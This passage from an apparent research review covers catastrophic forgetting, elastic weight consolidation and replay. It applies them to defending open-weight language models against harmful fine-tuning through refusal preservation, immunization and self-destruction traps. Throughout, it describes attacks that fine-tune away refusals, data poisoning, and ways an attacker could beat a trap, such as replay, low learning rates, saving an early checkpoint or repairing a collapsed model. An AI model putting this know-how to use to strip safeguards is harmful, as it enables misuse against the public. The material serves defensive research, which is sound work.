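The original paper also measured whether two tasks depend on the same weights. It scaled each task's Fisher matrix so that the diagonal sums to 1 and computed an overlap, which for diagonal matrices comes to

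$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{\hat{F}_{1,i}\,\hat{F}_{2,i}}$$

The score is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if the importances match. When the tasks differed only in a shuffled 8-by-8-pixel square, they shared weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, they used separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output.

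A harder test used Atari games, ten at a time, drawn from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to human level. The agents played them in random order, with returns to earlier games. Each game was worth up to 1 point, given for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 without EWC, whereas agents with EWC learned several games, though they scored less than ten separate networks would have. These agents combined EWC with a short-term replay memory for each game, a module that recognised which game they were playing, and a few game-specific parameters in each layer.

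### Where EWC fails

To find out why the Atari agents fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher importance did less damage than uniform noise, so the importance estimate is informative. But noise confined to directions with zero Fisher importance did as much damage as the low-importance noise, when it should have done none. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

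The diagonal estimate also introduces error by ignoring interactions between weights. For example, if the old loss is $5(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$, both importances are 10. The estimate predicts that moving from the origin to either $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$ raises the loss by 10. The first move actually raises it by 20, and the second leaves it unchanged. EWC would therefore penalise the harmless move as much as the damaging one.

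The importances are also computed at a single point in weight space. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used the Fisher matrix to identify the directions in which a language model's refusals are fragile, and analysed what happens when harmless fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to them. The fine-tuning gradient changes direction as the weights move. If this bends the path towards the fragile directions, the displacement along them grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that displacement, so early in training, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. The fragile directions also rotate. The theorem assumes that the path bends in this way, so it doesn't show that every fine-tuning run does, but it explains how importances computed before fine-tuning can mislead.

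EWC also does badly when new tasks add new classes to the same set of possible answers. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) reports that EWC and related methods perform well only when successive tasks are related and keep the same kind of output, and that they tend to fail otherwise, even when nobody is attacking them.

### Replay and its variants

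The simplest form of replay keeps some old examples and mixes them into each new batch. The network minimises the old and new losses together, and the gradient from the old examples counteracts any update that would damage the old skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that interleaving the data prevents forgetting, but considered it impractical for learning many tasks because the store of examples would have to grow with the number of tasks.

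Generative replay avoids storing the old data. A generative model produces imitations of it, and the network trains on these alongside the new task, as in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). A network that is itself a generator can train on its own earlier outputs. *Memory Replay GANs* (2018) uses this method in image generators in place of an EWC-style penalty, and links it to the older technique of pseudorehearsal.

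Dark experience replay (DER) stores more about each old example. Along with the input $x$, it keeps the logits $z$, the raw scores that the old network gave to every possible answer before they became probabilities. The new training minimises

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current logits. A label only records the right answer, while the logits also record how plausible the old network found all the others, so each stored example constrains the new network more tightly.

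In the two-weight example, replay would end at the same point as EWC because the old loss is a parabola with its axes along the two weights. The old loss in real networks doesn't have this shape. Replay measures it at the current weights, however far they have moved, while EWC keeps using an approximation made before the new training began. Heng and Soh (2023) ran into this problem in *Selective Amnesia*, when they adapted EWC to make image generators forget chosen concepts. With the penalty alone, the generators gradually got worse at generating everything else, and adding generative replay helped.

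### Preserving refusals during fine-tuning

In *Unforgotten Safety* (December 2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues treated the loss of safety in fine-tuning services as a continual-learning problem, where the old task is refusing harmful requests and the new one is the customer's own task. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on grade-school maths, classifying film reviews, or writing Python. The methods that store safety data kept 5% as many examples as the customer's data contained, which is 250 for maths and 500 for code.

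Besides EWC and DER, they tested four methods. A-GEM computes the gradient on stored safety examples at each step and removes the part of the customer's update that conflicts with it. Refresh Learning replays stored examples and adds small unlearning steps, scaled by the inverse of the Fisher matrix so that they mostly disturb weights unimportant for safety. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's final internal activations on the customer's data, so it needs no stored examples. MagMax merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

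The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, according to an automated judge and averaged over three test sets. With entirely harmless customer data, the results for maths and code were:

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: score | Code: attack success | Code: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
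| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

On maths, EWC left most of the damage in place, and on code it reduced the new skill by more than half. This would be expected if the penalty often falls on the wrong weights. The methods that use stored safety data all did far better. But LwF also did well without stored data, so the important difference may be whether a method constrains what the model computes or its weights.

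They next replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful examples, and tested DER, A-GEM and LwF but not EWC. On maths, plain fine-tuning now gave an attack success rate of 76.7%, compared with 2.3% for DER and 16.6% for A-GEM. With 30% harmful data, DER still held at 4.8%, while plain fine-tuning reached 84.8%. LwF stood at 2.7% with a tenth of the data harmful and jumped to 55.6% with a fifth. (Its reported results at a tenth are almost identical to its results on clean data for all three tasks, which is odd beside that collapse and may be a reporting error.)

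After the maths run with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. With only 50 stored examples, DER still held the attack success rate to 3.5%. It also reduced the rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. All three models are small and old, and none of these experiments tested fine-tuning on harmful data alone.

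These methods work only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses them, so they can't protect an open-weight model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) make this objection to all such methods in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, and instead protect the model before release. During reinforcement learning, their method maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a set distance of the current one, measured by how much the answer probabilities change. When a model was trained on maths this way and then fine-tuned on code, its accuracy on a maths benchmark was 22% higher than with the standard algorithm. The guarantee covers only models within the chosen distance, which an attacker can exceed.

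### Both methods in reverse

A Fisher diagonal computed on general text estimates which weights can't change much without damaging general capability. Weighted by these estimates, EWC's penalty approximates the curvature formula with less computation. EWC keeps the penalty small, whereas a trap would need it to be large for harmful runs. Before release, the developer could do trial runs on harmful and ordinary data, compute the penalty for each, and train the model to raise the penalty for harmful runs relative to ordinary ones, while also training it to keep its present abilities.

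No published defence appears to use Fisher importance in this way. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) catalogues fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, and the self-destruction methods it describes work by simulating an attack step, by opposing gradients, or by training on irrelevant answers. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduces one of these methods, also surveys related work but describes no method built on Fisher importance. Most language-model research that does use Fisher importance uses it to protect existing behaviour. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), for example, estimates the Fisher matrix at the start of fine-tuning and uses it to weight a penalty on parameter changes, to keep the model's refusals intact.

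*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) describes the most similar defence. It reshapes a matrix with the same formula as the Fisher matrix, but computed on harmful data. The method tries to increase the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, each step at a size suited to the steep direction covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the flat one, so training can be slow. Because a high ratio doesn't guarantee slow training, the method also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. The paper reports strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning with general ability largely intact. This is an anchoring defence, whereas a Fisher trap would need the high curvature to be in the general loss.

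Researchers have also caused forgetting deliberately by altering the training data, and EWC did not prevent it. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that made networks protected by EWC lose a chosen earlier task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and added calculated noise to the images of the last one. Under EWC, this noise raised the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 5.2 to 29.1 points, while random noise of the same maximum size raised it to 12.2. The attack did not need the earlier data, because it could reconstruct usable imitations from the network. A developer could not use this approach to defend against harmful fine-tuning, because the attacker picks the data.

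The known faults of Fisher importance would also affect a trap. If the estimate understates the importance of some weights, ordinary fine-tuning could set off the trap by changing weights that looked safe. The estimate may also fail for attacks that use LoRA, which needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues multiplied the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets by a Fisher matrix computed on safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the resulting score separated most of the datasets that damaged refusals from those that did less harm, but with LoRA it had no clear relationship to the damage. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which a matrix computed beforehand doesn't cover.

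High curvature can also be an artefact of how the weights are stored. If a loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ and the developer stores the weight as $w = 100u$, the curvature rises from 1 to 10,000, but the model computes the same thing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use a more elaborate version of this to slow all further training. They enlarge selected components of the weight matrices and insert extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. They also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of such methods, including theirs, by making the model somewhat larger. Their proof concerns the speed of training and does not establish whether an attacker could use the same approach to remove a trap designed to damage the model. A developer would still have to show that the fragility came from what the model computes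 and that rewriting the weights could not remove it.

An attacker would probably respond with replay, mixing ordinary text into the harmful data and using the released model's own outputs as the old behaviour to imitate. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected EWC to work because a large network probably has a solution to the new task close to the old one. A trap works only if the opposite is true of harmful tasks, so that no weights within the attacker's reach make the model both compliant and capable. The two-weight example does not meet this condition, since an attacker who adds either EWC or replay learns more than half of the new task with a loss of only 0.083 on the old one.

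## How much large language models forget, and whether the skill is gone

Large language models forget much less than early neural networks did, which helps an attacker who wants weights that are both compliant and capable. Ordinary fine-tuning usually lowers a model's scores on some abilities by a few points and leaves others unchanged. When a score does collapse, the skill is often still in the weights, and the fine-tuning has only changed when the model uses it.

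### Scale, pretraining and spare capacity

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) compared large pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks forgot much less, and their resistance to forgetting grew with the size of the model and of the pretraining dataset. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) relays one suggested reason, that hidden representations become more orthogonal as models grow, so the representations of different tasks overlap less.

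Later studies found less benefit from model size. *RL's Razor* (2025), which is mainly about why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, reports that supervised fine-tuning improved the new task at the expense of old ones at every model size tested, although larger models started with better general abilities. Longer pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, apparently because longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change.

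Spare capacity may explain part of the disagreement. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most 3 megabytes. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changes to its old predictions. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter had room for both. Among models pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. A larger model therefore helps reduce forgetting if the developer doesn't fill the extra capacity with more pretraining data. This probably makes little difference to harmful fine-tuning, since a few dozen examples take up almost no capacity.

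### What current models lose

The broadest recent measurements come from Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data, and compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. One method was instruction tuning, which trains on sample answers, here 60,000 of them. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In a comparison under matched conditions, instruction tuning lowered the scores by 12.7% on average and DPO by less than 3%. Model size had no consistent effect, but the model family did:

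| Average change after instruction tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Some of these changes are hard to call forgetting. A model that gives shorter answers may know as much as before, and Thede and colleagues accept that some users would prefer the new behaviour. Some losses were also easy to reverse. When DPO was applied after instruction tuning, Llama's loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. But a single benchmark can miss real damage. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro after training on legal data, while its performance across languages dropped by 16.4%.

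*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that Thomson Reuters built by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, describes forgetting in large models as "subtle and gradual", with sudden collapse now rare. The larger Thomson model started as Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, and its final training run took three weeks and updated all the weights. Its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9% and its maths score from 94.9% to 94.0%, while its average on general tests rose from 73.5% to 76.7%. The developers used replay and regularisation throughout, so these figures show how little a model can forget when it is trained carefully, and an attacker can use the same methods.

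### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA can only make low-rank changes to the weights, so one might expect it to forget less than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B both ways on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, this average was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank they tried. But LoRA also learned less, solving 22.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

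On mathematics, LoRA forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 61.6% on the general tests against full fine-tuning's 61.3%. Its best score on grade-school problems was 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full fine-tuning. With question-and-answer data instead of raw text, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming and forgot less. For maths, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

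Newer comparisons disagree about whether LoRA protects old skills. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B after both had learned about the same amount. On a set of medical exam questions, the model lost 50.4% of its previously correct answers with LoRA and 46.5% with full fine-tuning. On three other tests, the two methods were within about a point of each other. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), LoRA learned less and also forgot more, and Marek and colleagues found the same with a 205-million-parameter model. Yet *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), which compares six methods that train only a small number of parameters, reports that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.

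The learning rate accounts for some of this. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at high learning rates. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the finding of Biderman and colleagues when each method used the learning rate at which it learned best. When lower rates were also tried, full fine-tuning could always produce a model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Thede and colleagues found that LoRA also learned and forgot more at higher ranks. A defender therefore can't assume that full fine-tuning will damage the model or that LoRA won't, since the result depends on settings the attacker picks.

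### Losing a skill and losing access to it

A low score after fine-tuning can mean that training has overwritten whatever the skill depends on, or that the skill is intact but the usual prompts no longer bring it out. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt is asking for, and that fine-tuning mainly skews this inference towards the tasks in the new data. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) summarises their experiments as showing that a different prompt could restore lost capabilities. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the fine-tuned model must still have had those capabilities.

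Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of loss. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and universities, and then trained it to answer questions about the same people. This second step taught the model how to answer questions but no new facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to around 10%.

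To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took copies of the model at various points, trained each copy briefly on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during the first 150 steps of training on the new people recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and a copy taken at the end recovered to 96%. The researchers named this pattern spurious forgetting.

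Zheng and colleagues repeated the "absolutely obedient agent" attack from Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model's safety score, the share of harmful requests that failed to jailbreak it, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained the model for ten rounds on ten harmful requests paired with its own earlier refusals, and the score returned to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught it from scratch what to refuse, so that ability had probably survived the attack too.

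Fast relearning is the most common evidence that a skill has survived, but it has to be compared with how fast a similar model learns the skill for the first time. If relearning takes 10 steps and learning from scratch takes 1,000, the first model has clearly kept something. Without that comparison, the first model may just learn quickly. The experiment with invented people avoids this problem by using held-out questions. The birthdays they ask for were not in the retraining data, so the model could not have learned them during retraining, however quickly it learns.

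### Why access fails before the skill does

Palit and colleagues found that a model partly recovered lost facts without retraining on them. They first trained the model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and B's from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers were all in B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then began to decline slowly.

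They traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Let $z_a(t)$ be the model's logits (raw answer scores) for old fact $a$ after $t$ steps. The change since the start of fine-tuning splits into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for the individual fact. Suppose the right answer, Lyon, has a logit of 10, and Boston, in the other half of the answers, has a logit of 7. If fine-tuning adds 5 to every logit in Boston's half, Boston rises to 12 and the model answers Boston, though it may still rank Lyon above every other answer in Lyon's half. When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline caused by changes to individual facts.

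They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning it on new facts, they removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Further training on one kind of new fact also brought back many of the old facts, but with another kind, recall of the old facts kept declining until the researchers edited the weights. They tested only one small model, so the size of the effect could well differ in others.

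Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long models keep a skill after losing access to it. They pretrained small models on sentences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing sentences with the omitted rules, but they could still make sense of those rules in their input for orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

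Two kinds of movement explain the difference. The optimiser they used, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and it has moved only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

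$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

At all three learning rates Luo and colleagues tried, the change in behaviour followed the first formula and the decay of the internal representations followed the second. At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour takes ten times as many steps to change, but the representations take a hundred times as many to decay. If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, an attacker who lowers the learning rate gets more time in which the model complies and still has its skills. Luo and colleagues did not test this. Their fine-tuning data were a narrower version of the pretraining data, while harmful fine-tuning trains new answers to old prompts.

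They also pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. When they reintroduced French before this deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately. Relearning was much weaker after that, so a skill that has been missing for a long time may really be disappearing. In two Qwen coding models, the delay between losing a skill and losing its internal representations appeared only in some cases.

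### The natural cost of harmful fine-tuning

The natural cost of harmful fine-tuning is the general capability that an undefended model loses in the process, and it is the baseline for judging a self-destruction defence. The loss depends on how the attacker trains, and a sensible attacker looks for the cheapest way to reach the desired level of compliance $h$. With $H$ for harmfulness and $C$ for capability, as before, the natural cost is

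$$N(h) = \min_{\theta'\,:\;H(\theta') \ge h} \left[1 - \frac{C(\theta')}{C(\theta_0)}\right]$$

where the minimum covers all the fine-tuned weights $\theta'$ that the attacker can reach within the attack budget.

In the TamperBench results of Hossain and colleagues, every model attacked lost 10% or less on MMLU-Pro at a harmfulness score of 0.74. The loss could be far smaller, since 10% was the limit the researchers had set. Without that limit, the most harmful settings lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 69%. If a developer attacked a defended model with those settings and reported a 69% loss, none of that loss would be due to the defence. A fair test runs the same attacks on an undefended copy and compares the smallest loss from a successful attack on each.

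Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measure forgetting indirectly in *Safety Anchor*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary tasks, such as maths problems and sorting news stories, with a tenth of the examples replaced by harmful ones. A moderation model then classed 70.7% of the undefended model's answers to harmful requests as harmful, compared with 5.7% with their defence. Average performance on the ordinary tasks was 78.1% without the defence and 78.2% with it, so becoming harmful barely affected that performance. But the models were being trained on those same tasks, which would hide any forgetting, and the paper reports no scores for other skills.

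Chen and colleagues also report on Snowdon, a version of Qwen3.5-397B that they retrained to follow a different set of values. They did not intend to make it harmful, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. Its average on general tests rose from 73.5% to 75.3%, although its coding score dropped by three points. Snowdon is an example, at 397 billion parameters, of a model losing much of its resistance to harmful requests and hardly any capability, though it is no substitute for a test with a real attack.

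All of these figures may understate how much the models forget, because they come from only a few tests. The Qwen model that gained on MMLU-Pro while losing 16.4% across languages would have looked undamaged to an evaluator who used only MMLU-Pro. Harmful fine-tuning could have similar side effects, and some might matter to an attacker, such as one who wants to run scams in several languages.

### How far the model has to move

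Harmful fine-tuning would naturally make a model forget a lot if the model had to change a lot before it complied. Lu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on harmful examples while holding the weights close to their starting point. The harmful score rose from 8 at step 60 to 73 at step 600, while the distance from the original weights went from 0.90 to 0.88. Almost all of the change in behaviour came from the weights moving to new values at about the same distance from the starting point. Learning an ordinary task without any constraint moved the weights by more than 2.

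They repeated the test with a limit on how far the model's internal representations could drift. Between steps 120 and 480, the harmful score rose from 12 to 59 while the drift stayed at about 35, again less than in ordinary training. It is therefore not possible to tell from either kind of distance whether a model is still safe.

In a third experiment, they restricted each weight update to a random rank-1 form by using LoRA with rank 1, freezing the matrix $A$ at random values, and training only $B$. The attack succeeded in every trial, and they conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space. That is a little strong, because $B$ still has thousands of trainable numbers for every weight matrix, which gave the optimiser plenty of room to search. Still, an attacker clearly doesn't depend on any one direction.

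These tests did not measure general capability, but the curvature formula gives a rough estimate of the damage from how far the weights moved. If the loss on general skills is equally steep in both directions, an ordinary task that moves the weights by 2 would do about five times as much damage as a harmful run that moves them by 0.88. A trap would have to make that loss about five times as steep along the harmful path just for the harmful run to do as much damage as the ordinary one. To ruin the model, it would have to make the loss far steeper still, along every path that leads to compliance.

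A developer who does manage this has to check what kind of collapse the trap has caused. After 150 training steps on data about new people, the model that Zheng and colleagues studied scored only 10%, yet it still had nearly all of its knowledge. If a defended model fails in the same way, the attacker may be able to repair it with a small amount of ordinary data. The developer can try the repair first, by training the collapsed model briefly on some of the lost material and testing it on the rest.

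## What counts as using forgetting as a defence

Forgetting counts as a defence only when learning to comply with harmful requests itself causes the model to lose general capability. The loss doesn't count if the developer damaged the model before release, or if the attacker picked a learning rate that would wreck any model.

### The definition

Let $\theta_d$ be the weights that the developer releases after adding the defence. For the defended model, the counterpart of the natural cost $N(h)$ at harmfulness $h$ is

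$$N_d(h) = \min_{\theta'\,:\;H(\theta') \ge h} \left[1 - \frac{C(\theta')}{C(\theta_d)}\right]$$

where the minimum covers all the weights that the attacker can reach from $\theta_d$ within the attack budget. If $\delta$ is the largest loss that the attacker will accept, the defence has to achieve

$$N(h) \;\le\; \delta \;<\; N_d(h)$$

The developer also has to keep the released model about as capable as the original, and legitimate fine-tuning should reduce the defended model's capability no more than it would reduce the original's. If the attacker can't reach $h$ at all, there is no minimum to take, and the defence has worked by anchoring. In the other case, self-destruction, the attacker can reach compliant weights, but none of them are capable.

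Capability must also fall below the attacker's limit before harmfulness passes $h$, and stay below it for as long as the attacker keeps training. If harmfulness passes $h$ at step 40 and capability doesn't fall below the limit until step 60, the attacker can save a copy at step 50 and keep a working harmful model, no matter how far capability falls later.

Researchers can't compute this minimum because they can only try a finite number of attacks. The smallest capability loss among the successful attacks they try is an upper limit on $N_d(h)$. Experiments therefore can't prove that a self-destruction defence works, though they can refute one. Even if forty successful attacks each destroy at least 60% of the model's capability, a forty-first might destroy only 5%.

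The choice of $\delta$ is a judgement. Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of one tenth on MMLU-Pro. When a tampered model lost more than that, its scores on instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding tests also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases, so MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for those tests. When they relaxed the limit to a fifth, the attacks produced more harmful models, especially with two small Qwen models. They describe the limit as a practical safeguard against misleading harmfulness scores, and accept that some attacks that exceed it might still succeed.

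The harmfulness of a collapsed model is also hard to score. A judge that grades how specific and convincing an answer is will give nonsense a low score, so a low score can mean that the model either refused or broke down. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CTRAP* that a judge shown both the request and the answer sometimes accepts only an explicit refusal as safe, so it may count nonsense as harmful. With either kind of judge, evaluators have to measure the model's capability separately.

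### The immunization conditions

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues list four conditions for a successful defence: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability. Let $\theta_t$ be the defended model's weights after $t$ steps of harmful training, and $\phi$ the highest harmfulness that the developer will tolerate. The model has strong resistance if

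$$H(\theta_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t$$

so that no number of training steps makes it harmful. It has weak resistance if this holds only for the first $T$ steps, in which case the developer tries to make $T$ larger than the attacker can afford. The attack budget is therefore a number of training steps. Rosati and colleagues recommend setting $\phi$ at the harmfulness of the original model before any attack. A looser standard is that the defended model should end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they don't consider this a real defence.

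Stability means the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks at release. Generalisation means the defence also works against harmful data the developer did not have. For example, if the developer trained only on toxic text, the new data may be other toxic text, which is the same domain, or harmful questions and answers, which are a different one.

Trainability means that users can still teach the model harmless tasks at about the normal speed. If the defended model needs $t_1$ steps to reach the performance that the original reaches in $t_2$, then

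$$|t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Rosati and colleagues make this condition optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. They include it because users who couldn't train the model would have an innocent reason to remove the defence.

A self-destruction defence can fail the resistance condition and still work, since none of the four conditions covers capability after an attack. Judged by resistance alone, even the TamperBench attack that wrecked Qwen3-8B would count as a success for the attacker. To cover self-destruction, one can count the steps to a model that is both harmful and capable:

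$$T_{\text{useful}} = \min\{\,t : H(\theta_t) \ge h \;\text{ and }\; C(\theta_t) \ge (1-\delta)\,C(\theta_d)\,\}$$

Weak resistance then means that $T_{\text{useful}}$ exceeds the attack budget, and strong resistance means that no such step exists.

The test for self-destruction has to include trainability, because a model that loses its abilities under any fine-tuning would pass every other part. Trainability also has to cover the model's general abilities, not just the new task. A user could fine-tune a defended model to sort film reviews, get the expected accuracy and not notice that the model could no longer do arithmetic. The developer therefore has to run general benchmarks on a defended and an undefended copy after the same ordinary fine-tuning.

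The defence has to generalise so that unfamiliar harmful data sets off the collapse and unfamiliar harmless data does not. Existing methods already struggle with the first requirement. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four immunization methods, mainly on image generators and classifiers. They varied the attack by changing the harmful data, the fine-tuning strategy or the initial weights, one at a time. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an ordinary one.

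The number of training steps is also a poor measure of an attack's cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, reports resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of harmful fine-tuning. The paper calls this a fairly small amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, and suggests that high-quality harmful data may be harder to get than computing power. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while other researchers' tests show resistance to several hundred at best.

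This is one reason to consider self-destruction. Extra training steps always help an attacker against weak resistance, but under an ideal self-destruction defence they would make the model worse. Defences have not reliably achieved this so far. *A Few Steps Further* tested six defences and found that harmfulness had risen by the end of all 72 attacks on defended models, while only some of those models lost capability.

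Researchers have not settled on one definition of immunization. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) called the existing definition unclear and proposed another for linear models, based on the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature). Their definition also covers anchoring.

### Unlearning, anchoring and permanent damage

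Self-destruction is easy to confuse with other ways of making a model less useful to an attacker. If each approach worked as intended, the model would behave as follows:

| Approach | At release | After harmful fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | Capable, refuses | Capable, complies | Capable |
| Unlearning | Capable, lacks the harmful knowledge | Capable, still lacks it | Capable |
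| Anchoring | Capable, refuses | Capable, still refuses | Capable |
| Permanent damage | Incapable | Incapable | Incapable |
| Self-destruction | Capable, refuses | Complies, but incapable | Capable |

Yi and colleagues argue that unlearning is not enough to stop an attacker, because it removes only the chosen knowledge. They applied two unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the resulting models on 500 harmful examples. The methods slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models fitted the harmful data as well as an undefended model did. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact. Their method instead trains the model to lose its general language ability if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.

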